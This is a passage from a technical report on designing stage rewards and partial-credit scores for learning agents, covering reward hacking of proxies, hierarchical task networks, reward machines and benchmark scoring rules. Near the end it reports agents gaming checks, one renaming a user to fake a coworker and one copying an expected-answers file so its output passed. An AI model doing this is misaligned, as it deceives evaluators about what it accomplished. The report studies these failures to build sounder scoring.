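| Stages completed | Penalty per step | Cost of staying forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 111 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 (finished) | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns nothing for repeating a stage, and it always gets less reward for idling than for moving up. Zhou and colleagues proved that no other policy can improve on the resulting one without being more likely to have entered the worst tier, or less likely to have reached one of the better tiers, by some point in time.

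However, two policies can each be better on one of those counts, and the penalties then favour early stages over finishing. Suppose an agent can get wood in one step by jumping into a pit that it can never leave, or in two steps by walking along a path. From the path, it can fetch iron in one step and use the factory to build the bridge in another. The penalty for jumping is 11.1 for the first step and 9.9 for staying in the pit forever, 21.0 in total. The total penalty for taking the path and building the bridge is about 22.05. Under this reward, the agent does better to jump and never build the bridge. A designer who knows about the pit can put it in the lowest tier, but can't detect it from the stage count alone.

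In the four-flag grid, agents with tiered rewards learned faster than agents with a fixed step penalty or with tier-based shaping. They also learned faster in three small environments with image observations. More tiers usually helped, but with a discount factor of 0.99, each tier multiplies the penalties by about 100, so the worst penalty in a six-tier task is about 100 million times the mildest. Neural networks usually need rewards in a narrow range, and when Zhou and colleagues compressed the penalties to between −1 and 0, the better tiers became almost indistinguishable. They think this is why learning got worse with more than five tiers in one environment.

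### Stage counts as a proxy for completion

A stage count is a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to train an agent on a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties do not count as opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives one point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is safe, because no set of rooms has a higher count and a lower true value than another. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom, which are worth only 2.5 together, and 1 point for the kitchen.

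Now suppose that the owner only cares whether the whole house is clean. If the robot always does what it sets out to do, giving it one point per room works, because a finished house scores more than an unfinished one. But when results depend on chance, this reward can favor a robot that never finishes the house. A robot that cleans all three rooms half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 1.5 points, while one that always cleans exactly two rooms gets 2.

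Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Because policies can vary continuously, two different sets of weights must disagree about some pair of policies outside those two cases. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that choose nearly the same action every time.

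Under a stage count, a policy that finishes with probability below 4/(5 + *B*), where *B* is the finishing reward, can earn less than one that never finishes. This threshold stays above zero however large *B* is, so no finite bonus makes the count unhackable. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because, from a given starting point, it changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the shaped reward ranks all policies just as the finishing reward does.

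Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that excludes sets of policies whose patterns of behaviour all lie on a single line. The result does not guarantee that a stage count is a safe proxy.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never encounter those policies. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. The flat count that Yin and colleagues used was hackable in this sense, yet it accounted for most of their robot's improvement.

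*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A designer can approximate this test by comparing task success before and after training. The kitchen robot trained with 52 signals per task, for example, did no better after training than before.

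## Which reward specifications survive decomposition

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies however the task is divided into stages. Plain rewards for completing stages don't guarantee this, so a designer who uses them has to compare the rewards for different routes through the task. Listing every route soon becomes impractical, since ten compound tasks with two methods each allow 1,024 combinations of methods even without reordering any steps. A hierarchical task network (HTN) allows a much shorter check, which needs only one small sum per method.

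A reward specification **survives decomposition** if it never ranks one complete valid execution of a task above another only because of the order, method or level of detail used. A complete valid execution carries out all the primitive tasks that some full decomposition produces, in an order that the constraints allow. The reward may still favour one execution for other reasons, such as a step penalty that favours the faster run or a bonus that the designer deliberately added for a sturdier bridge.

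Survival is a minimum requirement. It concerns finished runs only, so a reward can survive and still pay an agent more for stopping halfway.

### The equal-value test

The test below was derived for this report and has not been published, so the full proof follows. It covers specifications that give a fixed reward each time the agent carries out a particular primitive task and sum these rewards without discounting. It assumes that every compound task can appear in some decomposition of the initial task, and that the methods can reduce every compound task to primitive tasks. For now, it also ignores preconditions.

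Under these assumptions, all complete executions earn the same total exactly when the designer can give each compound task a value equal to the summed values of its parts under every one of its methods. The value of a primitive task is its pay. If a method replaces *c* with *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ, then

V(*c*) = V(*t*₁) + … + V(*t*ₖ)

A method that replaces *c* with nothing requires V(*c*) = 0.

Suppose first that such values exist. Decomposition begins with the initial task alone. Each time a method replaces a compound task with its parts, the sum of the values stays the same. When only primitive tasks remain, the sum is the total reward, so this total equals the initial task's value for every complete execution.

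Now suppose instead that every complete execution earns the same total, and let *c* be any compound task. Some decomposition of the initial task contains *c*. If we break down everything else in it in one fixed way, and break down *c* in any two ways, the two resulting executions earn the same total and share everything outside *c*. Both breakdowns of *c* must therefore earn the same amount, which we call V(*c*). Breaking down the parts of any method for *c* completely gives one of these breakdowns, so it earns V(*c*). It also earns the sum of the parts' values, so V(*c*) equals that sum, which completes the proof.

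Ordering plays no role in either half, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Brand and colleagues' example of going to work shows how the test works. Suppose a person can leave the house by walking downstairs, or by calling the elevator and riding down. They can then travel by bus, or walk to a station, take a train and walk to the office. Setting up at the office is a single step worth one point.

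| Task | Method | One point per step | Equal-value pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the house | walk downstairs | 1 | 1 |
| leave the house | call the elevator, ride down | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| travel | take the bus | 1 | 1 |
| travel | walk, take the train, walk | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |

If each step earns one point, a journey to work earns 3, 4, 5 or 6 points, and taking the elevator and the train earns twice as much as taking the stairs and the bus. With the rewards in the last column, every journey earns 3 points.

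The designer runs the test from the bottom up. They set a compound task's value by summing the parts of any method whose parts already have values, then check the task's other methods against that value. Each method takes one sum, so ten tasks with two methods each need 20 sums.

The check is also local, so a designer who adds a cycling method to "travel" only has to make that method's parts add up to 1. The other sums don't change. Splitting a stage works the same way because the new parts are a method for the old stage, so dividing the stage's reward among them passes the check. The gold-or-gem weights also pass because they give every route a total of 1.

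Often the simplest solution is to reward the compound tasks themselves. A detector for "outside the house" triggers whether the person used the stairs or the elevator. In the HTN, this reward acts like an extra step at the end of every method for leaving the house, so it adds the same amount to each method. Giving one point each for being outside, being at the office and being set up gives every journey 3 points without fractions.

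### Flat counts, chain counts and loops

A flat count rewards each listed step with 1. As long as no run repeats a listed step, the value of a compound task is the number of listed steps it produces, so the count survives decomposition only if all methods for a task produce the same number. The two bridges meet this condition, with three steps each, but the journey to work does not.

A gated count gives the same total reward as a flat count on any complete valid execution, provided the gates accept the prerequisites of every method. A valid execution always finishes a step's prerequisites before the step itself, so the gates never withhold reward. Gating therefore does not equalise the rewards for two valid routes of different lengths.

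The theorem does not apply directly to a chain count, because the reward for a stage depends on what the agent did before. However, a run earns the full chain count only if it completes the listed stages in the listed order (assuming detectors that fire once, on completion). If one valid run earns the full count, the count survives only if every valid run does. A chain count that lists every step therefore survives only if the task has a single order and a single method. A shorter list can allow more variety. For example, "Outside the house, at the office, set up" works for all four journeys, since they all pass these points in this order.

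Recursion is more restrictive. Suppose "clear the table" has two methods. One carries a dish away and then clears the table again, and the other does nothing, for when the table is empty. The test requires

V(clear) = pay(dish) + V(clear)

so the pay for a dish must be zero. The same argument applies whenever a compound task can turn into itself plus some other steps, because the pay for those other steps must add up to zero. If no payment is negative, each of them must be zero. Negative payments allow loops whose parts cancel, such as +1 for opening a box and −1 for closing it.

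A designer can still reward a step the first time it happens. If every run has to remove at least one dish, the designer can rewrite the task as "carry the first dish" followed by "carry the rest". Only "carry the rest" is recursive, so a point for the first dish passes the test.

### Preconditions and discounting

Preconditions only rule out executions. If all executions earn the same total without preconditions, so do the ones that remain, and passing the test is still enough. But failing it no longer proves that anything is wrong, because the executions that would earn a different amount may be impossible. For example, the agent carries six dishes in every complete run if the table starts with exactly six, the agent cannot put one back, and it can stop only when the table is empty. A point per dish then does no harm, even though it fails the test.

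Differences in value between methods can also cancel out. Suppose the stairs take one step and lead to the street, where the person needs two steps to walk to a stop and take a bus. The elevator takes two steps and leads to a garage, where driving to work takes one. At one point per step, each way of getting to the office earns three points, even though neither "leave the house" nor "travel" has methods of equal value. The totals stop being equal if someone opens a door from the garage to the street, because a person can then take the elevator and the bus for four points. A designer who can pass the test should therefore do so even where the current preconditions make it unnecessary.

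The result no longer holds with discounting, because the return then depends on when each reward arrives. Suppose an agent can do two errands in either order, one taking 2 steps and the other 8, and receives a reward of 1 for completing each. Both orders finish at step 10, but with a discount factor of 0.9, doing the short errand first gives a return of 0.9² + 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.16, while doing the long one first gives 0.9⁸ + 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.78.

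The designer could give these two orders equal returns by making the reward for the long errand about 5.6 times as large. That factor depends on the durations, so it would be wrong on a map where they differ. A single reward at the end gives both orders the same return without any adjustment. Stage rewards cause the same problem in parallel work, as the example of two robots with five jobs showed.

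### How much memory a faithful reward needs

Equal pay is useful only if the program that issues the reward can also tell a valid run from an invalid one. For some tasks, that takes more memory than a reward machine has. In *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, Höller and colleagues treat the set of all action sequences that solve an HTN as a formal language, which makes it possible to compare HTNs with the standard classes of languages:

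- A machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as a reward machine, can recognise any **regular** language.
- **Context-free** languages may also need a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can remove only the top one.
- **Context-sensitive** languages may need memory that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

Each class contains the one before it.

| Kind of HTN | Languages | Example | Suitable machine |
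|---|---|---|---|
| no recursion | finite | the four ways to build a bridge | reward machine |
| totally ordered methods | exactly the context-free ones | as many steps out of a tunnel as in | reward machine with a stack, in many cases |
| partially ordered, no preconditions | strictly between context-free and context-sensitive | two such counts at once, interleaved | automaton with counters |
| extra actions allowed anywhere | regular | any run that includes the required steps | reward machine |

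Without recursion, a task can only grow to a limited size, so the HTN allows a finite number of sequences. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, a later paper by Höller, Behnke and colleagues, notes that these HTNs produce exactly the finite languages. A reward machine can recognise any finite language, though it may need many states.

**Totally ordered methods.** When every method puts its subtasks in a single sequence, the methods work like the rules of a context-free grammar. Suppose an agent has to walk into a tunnel, take a treasure and walk out again. The task "fetch" has two methods, "step in, fetch, step out" and "take the treasure", so every valid run has as many steps out as in. A machine with a fixed number of states must eventually use the same state for two different depths, and it then accepts the wrong number of steps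 out for one of them.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. In its maze task, an agent must find a treasure and return by the same path. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, it removes the top move whenever the agent makes the opposite one.

These pushdown reward machines are deterministic, so they cannot handle every totally ordered HTN. Suppose an agent can touch red and blue tiles in any sequence but must then touch the same colours in reverse order. A totally ordered HTN can describe this task with the methods "touch red, continue, touch red" and "touch blue, continue, touch blue", plus an empty method for the turning point. But no event marks the turning point, so after "red, red" the agent may have completed the task or may still be in the first half of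 a longer run. In the maze, picking up the treasure marks the turning point. A designer can often add such a marker, such as a button that the agent presses before it starts back.

**Partially ordered methods.** Suppose an agent must load some number of crates and then unload them all, and must also collect some number of letters and then deliver them all. It may interleave the two jobs, for example by loading three crates, collecting two letters, unloading the three crates and delivering the two letters. A stack would hold the machine's record of the letters on top of its record of the crates, so the machine could not reach the crate record without discarding the letter record.

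A context-free grammar cannot describe this task either. It has to order the two jobs when it applies a rule, so it can generate "crates, then letters" and "letters, then crates" but not every mixture. An HTN can break both jobs down first and order the steps afterwards. The proof by Höller and colleagues uses a sequence of four long blocks: load, collect, unload, deliver. If the language were context-free, some short stretch of this sequence would contain parts that the agent could repeat without making the run invalid. But a short stretch covers at most two neighbouring blocks, which never form a matching pair, so repeating any of it upsets the balance of crates or letters.

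HTNs without preconditions and effects still cannot produce every context-sensitive language. An algorithm can always decide whether such an HTN has a solution, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-sensitive grammar generates any strings.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine instead of a stack. On each move, the automaton can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract 1 from it, and it can test whether the counter is zero. In the paper's example, an agent must observe the letter A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A. The automaton needs two working states and one counter, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero. A reward machine is the special case that never changes a counter. The crates and letters need one counter each. In principle, two counters are enough to imitate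 any computer program, so counting automata can handle every kind of HTN in the table.

### Stacks and counters in training

Most training episodes have a time limit, which makes the set of possible runs finite, so a reward machine could in theory handle any of these tasks. The difficulty is the number of states it needs to represent the possible memory contents. Counting up to 50 crates in and out takes about 100 states, and interleaving a second count of the same size takes up to about 10,000. A stack that records a path of up to ten moves in four directions can have 1,398,101 different contents.

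An agent that sees the whole stack has to learn what to do for each possible stack. In the maze, the next move back depends only on the top symbol, so an agent that sees just this symbol has five cases to learn, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues compared four agents on mazes of three sizes. The agents with counters stored the path as a single large number.

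| What the agent used | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top of the stack | learned | learned | learned |
| whole stack | learned | failed | failed |
| counters | learned | failed | failed |
| counters, with updates for other counter values | failed | failed | failed |

The comparison puts counters at a disadvantage because a counting automaton can add only fixed amounts. Storing one move of a long path therefore took an exponential number of operations, and the researchers think many episodes ended early because they hit a limit on computing time. The agent that used the top of the stack and the counter agent with extra updates both learned to match As and Cs, a task where a single count is enough. The other two agents improved only towards the end of training.

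An agent can also do worse if it sees only part of the stack. In a delivery task, an agent that saw the next two types of destination learned faster than one that saw only the next, probably because it could choose a shop that was also close to the following stop. Under Varricchione and colleagues' test, an agent loses nothing by seeing only the top *k* symbols if every pair of situations that share those symbols has the same value and the same best actions. The test requires solving the task with the full stack first, so it is practical only for small versions of the task.

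The delivery task also shows a benefit for recursive tasks. Agents trained on four deliveries per episode later completed eight when a high-level policy chose among separately learned skills. The behaviour they had learned for the top of the stack worked regardless of how many deliveries were below it.

### Agents that take extra actions

Some planners allow task insertion, which lets the agent add any primitive tasks to those that the methods produce. Höller and colleagues proved that the resulting languages are always regular, so a reward machine is enough. Any long decomposition contains the steps of a short one, and the agent could have inserted the rest. The machine therefore only has to detect one of a finite number of short sequences, possibly with other steps in between. If methods have at most three parts and the HTN has two compound tasks, these sequences have at most 3² = 9 steps.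 Tracking preconditions takes more states, but still a fixed number.

The saving comes from dropping requirements. In the tunnel task, the shortest decomposition is "take the treasure" alone. When insertion is allowed, every run that includes this step is valid unless preconditions prevent it, and the agent never has to come out of the tunnel.

Höller and colleagues give a more general example. With insertion, an HTN can require an action at least twice, but it cannot require exactly three repetitions and nothing else. Once an action has succeeded and is still possible, doing it again leaves the situation unchanged, so no precondition can allow the third repetition and block the fourth. (This applies to actions whose effects do not depend on the situation.)

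A learning agent does many things that no HTN lists, but the designer does not need insertion to permit most of them. They are small movements, such as turning a wrist, which the labelling function does not turn into events, so the reward machine never reads them.

Extra subtasks are harder to handle when the HTN does list them, such as picking up grass while building an iron bridge. Picking up grass is harmless, so a specification that rejected the run would be too strict. But a specification that allowed any extra subtask would be too loose, because it would also accept an agent that opens six valves and closes five, or gives a patient a second dose.

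Giving every valid run the same total reward also conflicts with rewarding every step. If an agent can add a step to a complete run and the longer run is still valid, the two runs get the same total only if the added step earns no reward. When steps can be added this way, the specification therefore has to reward each required result once and give no reward for anything extra.

For most agents, it is better to permit extra subtasks selectively. The designer adds a compound task called "extras" with no ordering constraints. One of its methods produces a harmless subtask followed by "extras" again, and the other produces nothing. The agent may then pick up any amount of grass, while the number of valves and doses stays fixed. Because "extras" is recursive, the equal-value test requires its steps to have zero reward, which removes any incentive to collect grass. If the same subtask is also a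 rewarded step on another route, the program must distinguish the two uses.

### Leaving the order to the environment

In *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS*, Lauer, Zhang and colleagues study HTNs whose methods contain no ordering. The hierarchy then restricts only how many times each action occurs, so any order has to come from preconditions and effects.

This loses less than one might expect. Suppose a shipment has two methods, one that produces "load", "unload" and another shipment, and one that produces nothing. Every complete decomposition then has equal numbers of loads and unloads. If the first unloading closes the loading dock, all the loading has to come first, even though neither method specifies that order. The designer can also add "sign off" to the first method and have it prevent any further loading or unloading. Valid runs then consist of some number of loads,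 followed by the same number of unloads and then the same number of sign-offs. No context-free grammar can generate this set of runs.

Lauer and colleagues proved that deciding whether an unordered HTN has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any problem that can. Ordinary planning without a hierarchy has the same complexity. The known algorithms for totally ordered HTNs may take exponential time, and no algorithm can decide every case for partially ordered HTNs in general.

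The proof turns the methods into a grammar that produces the same numbers of actions, then into equations about those numbers. The last step is a planning problem with counters, in which only the goal refers to the counters' values. If such a problem is solvable, it has a solution of at most exponential length, which a search can check one action at a time without storing it all.

Lauer and colleagues therefore recommend unordered HTNs over partially ordered ones. They give only worst-case evidence and report no experiments, but the idea suits stage rewards well. When rewards are additive, a run's total depends only on the reward for each step and how many times the step occurs, and an unordered hierarchy restricts exactly those counts. A designer can set the rewards from an unordered hierarchy and let the environment enforce the order that the task physically requires.

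When the environment does not enforce an ordering, such as a safety inspection before a repair, the designer has to enforce it, either by making "inspected" a precondition of the repair or by gating the repair's reward on it. The designer still has to check what the agent could do in other orders, as with any HTN that guarantees only one working order.

### The cost of checking a run

To score a finished run, a program must decide whether the HTN could have produced it. If every method is totally ordered, this is the same problem as parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that the general problem is NP-complete. It remains NP-complete without preconditions, ordering or recursion, even when two levels of decomposition are enough to reach primitive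 tasks. Allowing inserted actions does not make it easier.

It is hard to work out which compound task produced which step. Suppose one guest accepts tea or coffee, another accepts only tea, and the log reads "tea, coffee". A program that assigns the tea to the first guest has only coffee left for the second, so it has to undo that choice. When each guest gets one drink, a standard matching algorithm finds the answer quickly. In the proof by Behnke and colleagues, some tasks produce many copies of the same step, and no fast method is known for those cases.

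The problem can be hard even after all the methods have done their work. Imagine many workers who each pack red and blue parcels in their own fixed order, while a shared log records only the colours. Brand and colleagues proved that deciding whether the workers could have produced a given log is NP-complete. They also found easier cases:

| Primitive tasks | Checking a finished run |
|---|---|
| one fixed sequence | compare it with the run |
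| no ordering | compare the number of times each action occurs |
| at most a fixed number of mutually unordered tasks | polynomial time |
| any number of separate sequences | NP-complete, even with two kinds of action |

In all four cases the program also has to check that each action was possible when the agent took it, which is quick.

The limit in the third row may ignore tasks that are not ordered relative to any other task. Ten workers with long task lists are therefore manageable in principle, because the program can track how far each one could have got, but the computation grows steeply with each extra worker.

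Checking a run is even harder when the HTN is written compactly with variables, as in "carry *x* to *y*". Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) show in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that this check is PSPACE-complete if every method produces at least one task. If methods may be empty, it is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases need exponential time. Both results hold whether the methods are totally ordered, partially ordered or unordered.

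A designer can avoid most of this trouble by recording more detail. For example, a log that records who packed each parcel is easy to check. More generally, if each event belongs to only one place in the hierarchy and happens at most once, the designer can tell from the log which method produced each step.

Rewarding steps during a run can be harder than scoring the run afterwards. Suppose the designer wants to reward a step only if the agent can still finish the task validly. Behnke and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide this for every HTN, because before the agent has done anything, the question is whether the HTN has any solution. A program can search for a valid ending, but if none exists it may search forever. Without recursion, the number of possible endings is finite, so the question can be decided. A gate avoids the question by checking only the step's prerequisites, but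 it sometimes rewards an agent that can no longer finish.

### Comparison of the specifications

The table shows when each specification gives all complete valid runs the same total reward, apart from any step costs and assuming no discounting. With discounting, only the specifications in the last two rows still give the same return to runs of equal length that start from the same state. "Shared milestones" are stages that every valid run passes in the same order.

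| Specification | Reordering | Parallel work | Alternatives | Refinement | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain count of every step | no | only if steps always finish in the listed order | no | only if the new steps have one fixed order | no |
| Chain count of shared milestones | yes, between milestones | yes, between milestones | yes, between milestones | yes, if the milestones stay the same | yes, between milestones |
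| Flat count | yes | yes | only if methods have equally many listed steps | only if every method gains equally many | only if every run includes each repeated step |
| Gated count | yes | yes | as for a flat count, with gates that accept every method | as for a flat count | as for a flat count |
| Equal-value pay | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the parts divide the stage's pay | yes, if the pay for each loop adds up to zero |
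| Finishing reward only | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finishing reward with potential-based shaping | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

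## Scoring finished runs by checkpoints

People who compare agents, or who decide whether one is ready for use, also count stages. They need to know how far an agent got in the runs it didn't finish, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show this. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes two pairs of runs on a spreadsheet task. In each pair, the agent had a skill (a package of instructions) in one run but not in the other. All four runs failed, but the skill raised the checklist score by 0.478 in one pair and lowered it by 0.278 in the other.

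A stage reward guides an agent while it learns, so its timing matters, whereas a partial score can be calculated after the run is over, using everything that happened and crediting early steps without discounting. The agent doesn't adapt to the score, so a loophole does harm only if a run happens to use it. But a score has to rank unfinished runs, which the survival test in the previous section doesn't cover.

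### Four rules and one failed lunch

Suppose a robot has to pack a lunch box that starts shut, and the list of stages is "open, chicken, apple, close". The robot opens the box and puts the apple in. It then picks up the chicken, drops it on the floor and shuts the box.

In *SiMDex*, Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on three real tasks. In two of them, the subtasks form a chain. Each subtask is worth one point, divided equally among two or three observable steps, and a robot that fails one subtask gets 0 for all later ones. A step counts only during its own subtask. If adding a food consists of reaching, grasping and placing it, the failed lunch earns 1 for opening the box and 2/3 for the chicken, for a total of 1.67 out of 4, or 0.42.

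Under a strict reading, a robot that packed both foods but started with the apple would get only 2 out of 4, the same score a chain count gives it in training. The rule is more reasonable in its original setting because the evaluators gave the robot one instruction at a time, so a robot that fetched the apple when told to fetch the chicken did not follow the instruction.

In the Drill task, the robot picks up a drill, aligns a workpiece with it and unscrews a cube from the workpiece. The first subtask includes pressing the trigger, but unlike the other steps, this isn't required before the robot goes on. If the robot skips it, it loses a third of a point and doesn't get it back by pressing the trigger later. A robot that skips the early press and then completes the whole job therefore scores 2.67 out of 3, or 89%. In the third task, Pick & Place, the instructions still fix the order of four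 objects, but failing with one doesn't affect the score for the others.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests language models that use software tools for a simulated user. The researchers list milestones, which are events that must happen, and use a graph to show which must come before others. A program matches the milestones to moments in the run and gives each match a similarity between 0 and 1. The score is the highest average similarity among the matchings that follow the required order.

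In one example, the agent has to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. It must switch the service on and look up the contact, then call the messaging tool, and the message must then appear in the database. The first two steps earn full marks in either order, but every milestone is mandatory. An agent that got the number by asking the user would miss the lookup milestone and score at most 0.75.

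The failed lunch also scores 0.75. The chicken's milestone gets 0 but does not block the later ones, so the robot still gets credit for closing the box, which it would not get under a gated count. A test can also contain minefields, which are events that must not happen. If one does, the whole score drops to 0. With "food on the floor" as a minefield, the failed lunch scores 0.

**Checkpoints with a bonus.** *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 office tasks. An agent's score on a task is half the share of checkpoint points it earns, plus 0.5 if it passes every checkpoint. With one point per stage, the failed lunch scores 0.5 × 3/4, or about 0.38.

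The formula does not depend on the order in which the agent passes checkpoints. However, each checkpoint is a small program, and some check the agent's actions instead of the result, so an agent that does the task in a different way may fail them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which builds on the same design, partly fixes this. If the final file is correct, the agent also gets credit for earlier checkpoints such as "read inputs", even when the log doesn't show those steps.

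**Goal conditions.** *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines household tasks by the states that count as finished, so any way of reaching one is acceptable. Its larger successor, BEHAVIOR-1K, does the same. The BEHAVIOR Challenge scores a run by the share of subgoals it meets, using whichever version of the goal the run matches best (*Challenge Leaderboard*). For the lunch, the conditions are chicken in the box, apple in the box and box closed. The failed run meets two of the three, so it scores 2/3.

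| Rule | Failed lunch | Both foods, apple first | Other valid orders | Planned alternatives | Unforeseen routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.42 | 0.50 | no | no | no |
| Milestone graph | 0.75, or 0 with a minefield | 1 | yes | only if they pass the same milestones | only if they pass the same milestones |
| Checkpoints with a bonus | 0.38 | 1 | usually | depends on each checkpoint | depends on each checkpoint |
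| Goal conditions | 0.67 | 1 | yes | yes | yes, if they reach the goal |

Goal conditions are the most permissive, but they can give a robot credit for doing nothing. According to its *Evaluation and Rules*, the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by the share of conditions that hold at the end of a run, averaged over 100 tasks. A robot that never moved would therefore score 1/3 on the lunch, because the box starts shut.

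*Interlock* (2026) closes this gap by leaving out any required condition that is true at both the start and the end. It also multiplies the credit for each criterion by the credit for its prerequisites, and gives a whole group 0 if an essential criterion in it fails. Under these rules, the idle robot scores 0, and the failed lunch scores 1/2 for one food out of two, or 0 if the chicken is essential.

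### When a partial score passes for success

Readers can easily mistake progress for completion. Lin and colleagues define "success rate" as the average score divided by the maximum. Their proposed system has a success rate of 47.2% on the Flick Wheel task, where the robot has to loosen a wheel and flick it off, but it did not finish the task in any of its ten trials. In each round of five trials, the robot earned a total of half a point on the last subtask, which has two half-point steps.

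*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports the completion rate and the partial score separately. It tests agents on 108 long computer tasks and compares the final state with about 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, to allow for different solutions. The best agent in its June 2026 results completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If completed tasks score 100%, that agent's unfinished tasks averaged about 43%. On the longest tasks, completion rates fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

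The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested completed 30.3% of the office tasks and scored 39.3% overall. Their scoring formula implies that it earned about 26% of the checkpoint points on the tasks it failed. Because half the score depends on completion, this partial credit added only nine percentage points to the total.

Some researchers turn partial credit into a pass by setting a threshold. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. *AgencyBench* (2026), which grades what the agent produces, sets the pass mark at 60%. Either threshold would pass the lunch without chicken if its score were 0.75. A threshold suits tasks where a partly finished result is useful, but not a task that ends with sending the message.

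### Documented misjudgements

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which builds its own graders, measured how badly a weighted average can miss a fatal error. For *Who Grades the Graders?*, they took 38 office tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. The automatic graders had given all the correct documents full marks, and they failed none of the corrupted ones. The score stayed at 1.0 in 25 cases and fell by between 0.4% and 10.7% in the other 13. With equal weights, one wrong item in 250 would lower the score by 0.4%.

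They also found graders that gave more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited original file. An AI judge was inconsistent, giving three copies of the same output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

A score can also favour agents that do too little. In 224 of the 1,032 ToolSandbox scenarios, the test withholds a tool that the task requires, and the agent should recognise that it cannot finish. Calling certain tools with invented information hits a minefield. A small Mistral model scored 76.8 on these scenarios, the highest of 13 models, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Over all scenarios, the Mistral model scored 29.8 and GPT-4o scored 73.0. The Mistral model seldom hit a minefield because it often failed to call tools. Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect. A scorer can expose this problem by including solvable versions of the same tasks and requiring an agent to do well on both.

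Scoring only the final state also misses damage done during the run. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops one on the way and leaves the cabinet open. It meets three of four conditions and scores 0.75. The paper's revised score removes the credit for the dropped appliance, which leaves 0.5. In another example, a robot drops a chopping board that no goal condition mentions. The original score is 0.67, and adding conditions for the board and a box lowers it only to 0.63. If dropping the board were dangerous, a minefield, which sets the score to zero when a forbidden event occurs, would be more suitable.

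Valid runs can lose credit too. Shi and colleagues report that in one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent that schedules a meeting by a slightly different route can get 0. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a new version of the office benchmark, notes that several original checkers reject correct answers over small formatting differences. One checker fails agents for omitting results that the task never requested. The new version has improved checkers for such tasks and reports completion and checkpoint progress separately.

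Even a sound scoring rule gives noisy scores. When Rasouli and colleagues reran a contest-winning robot policy with its published settings, its scores on three of the 50 tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that small random variations in the simulator caused the differences. A difference of that size between two agents on one task may therefore mean very little.

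### Training on the score

Once a score becomes a reward, the agent learns to exploit the score's errors. Agents look for shortcuts even without such training. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one agent could not find the coworker it had to question, so it gave another user that coworker's name. A checkpoint that looked only for a message to someone of that name would accept this. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial reports but instead opened the file of expected answers and copied it word for word, and its output passed. Training on that score would make such copying more common.

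As with stage rewards, training on checkpoint scores can favour a policy that never finishes. For example, one policy might always pass three of four equal checkpoints, while another finishes 60% of the time and otherwise scores zero. If the score is the fraction of checkpoints passed, the first policy averages 0.75 and the second 0.60. If half the score is reserved for completion, the first averages about 0.38 and the second still averages 0.60.

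Scoring the final state removes one problem with stage rewards, because an agent gains nothing by repeating a stage. To give feedback before the end of a run, a designer can use the share of goal conditions met as a potential, with the precautions described earlier.

Shi and colleagues recommend combining strict tests of the essential facts with detailed scores for everything else. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, reduces the whole score to 0 if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. This suits a final judgement, but in training it could leave an untrained agent with no reward, which is the problem stage rewards were meant to solve. The designer can instead let the strict tests control only the reward for finishing and keep a modest, fixed total for partial progress. Evaluation should use a separate test that the agent has not trained on.

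### An audit with test runs

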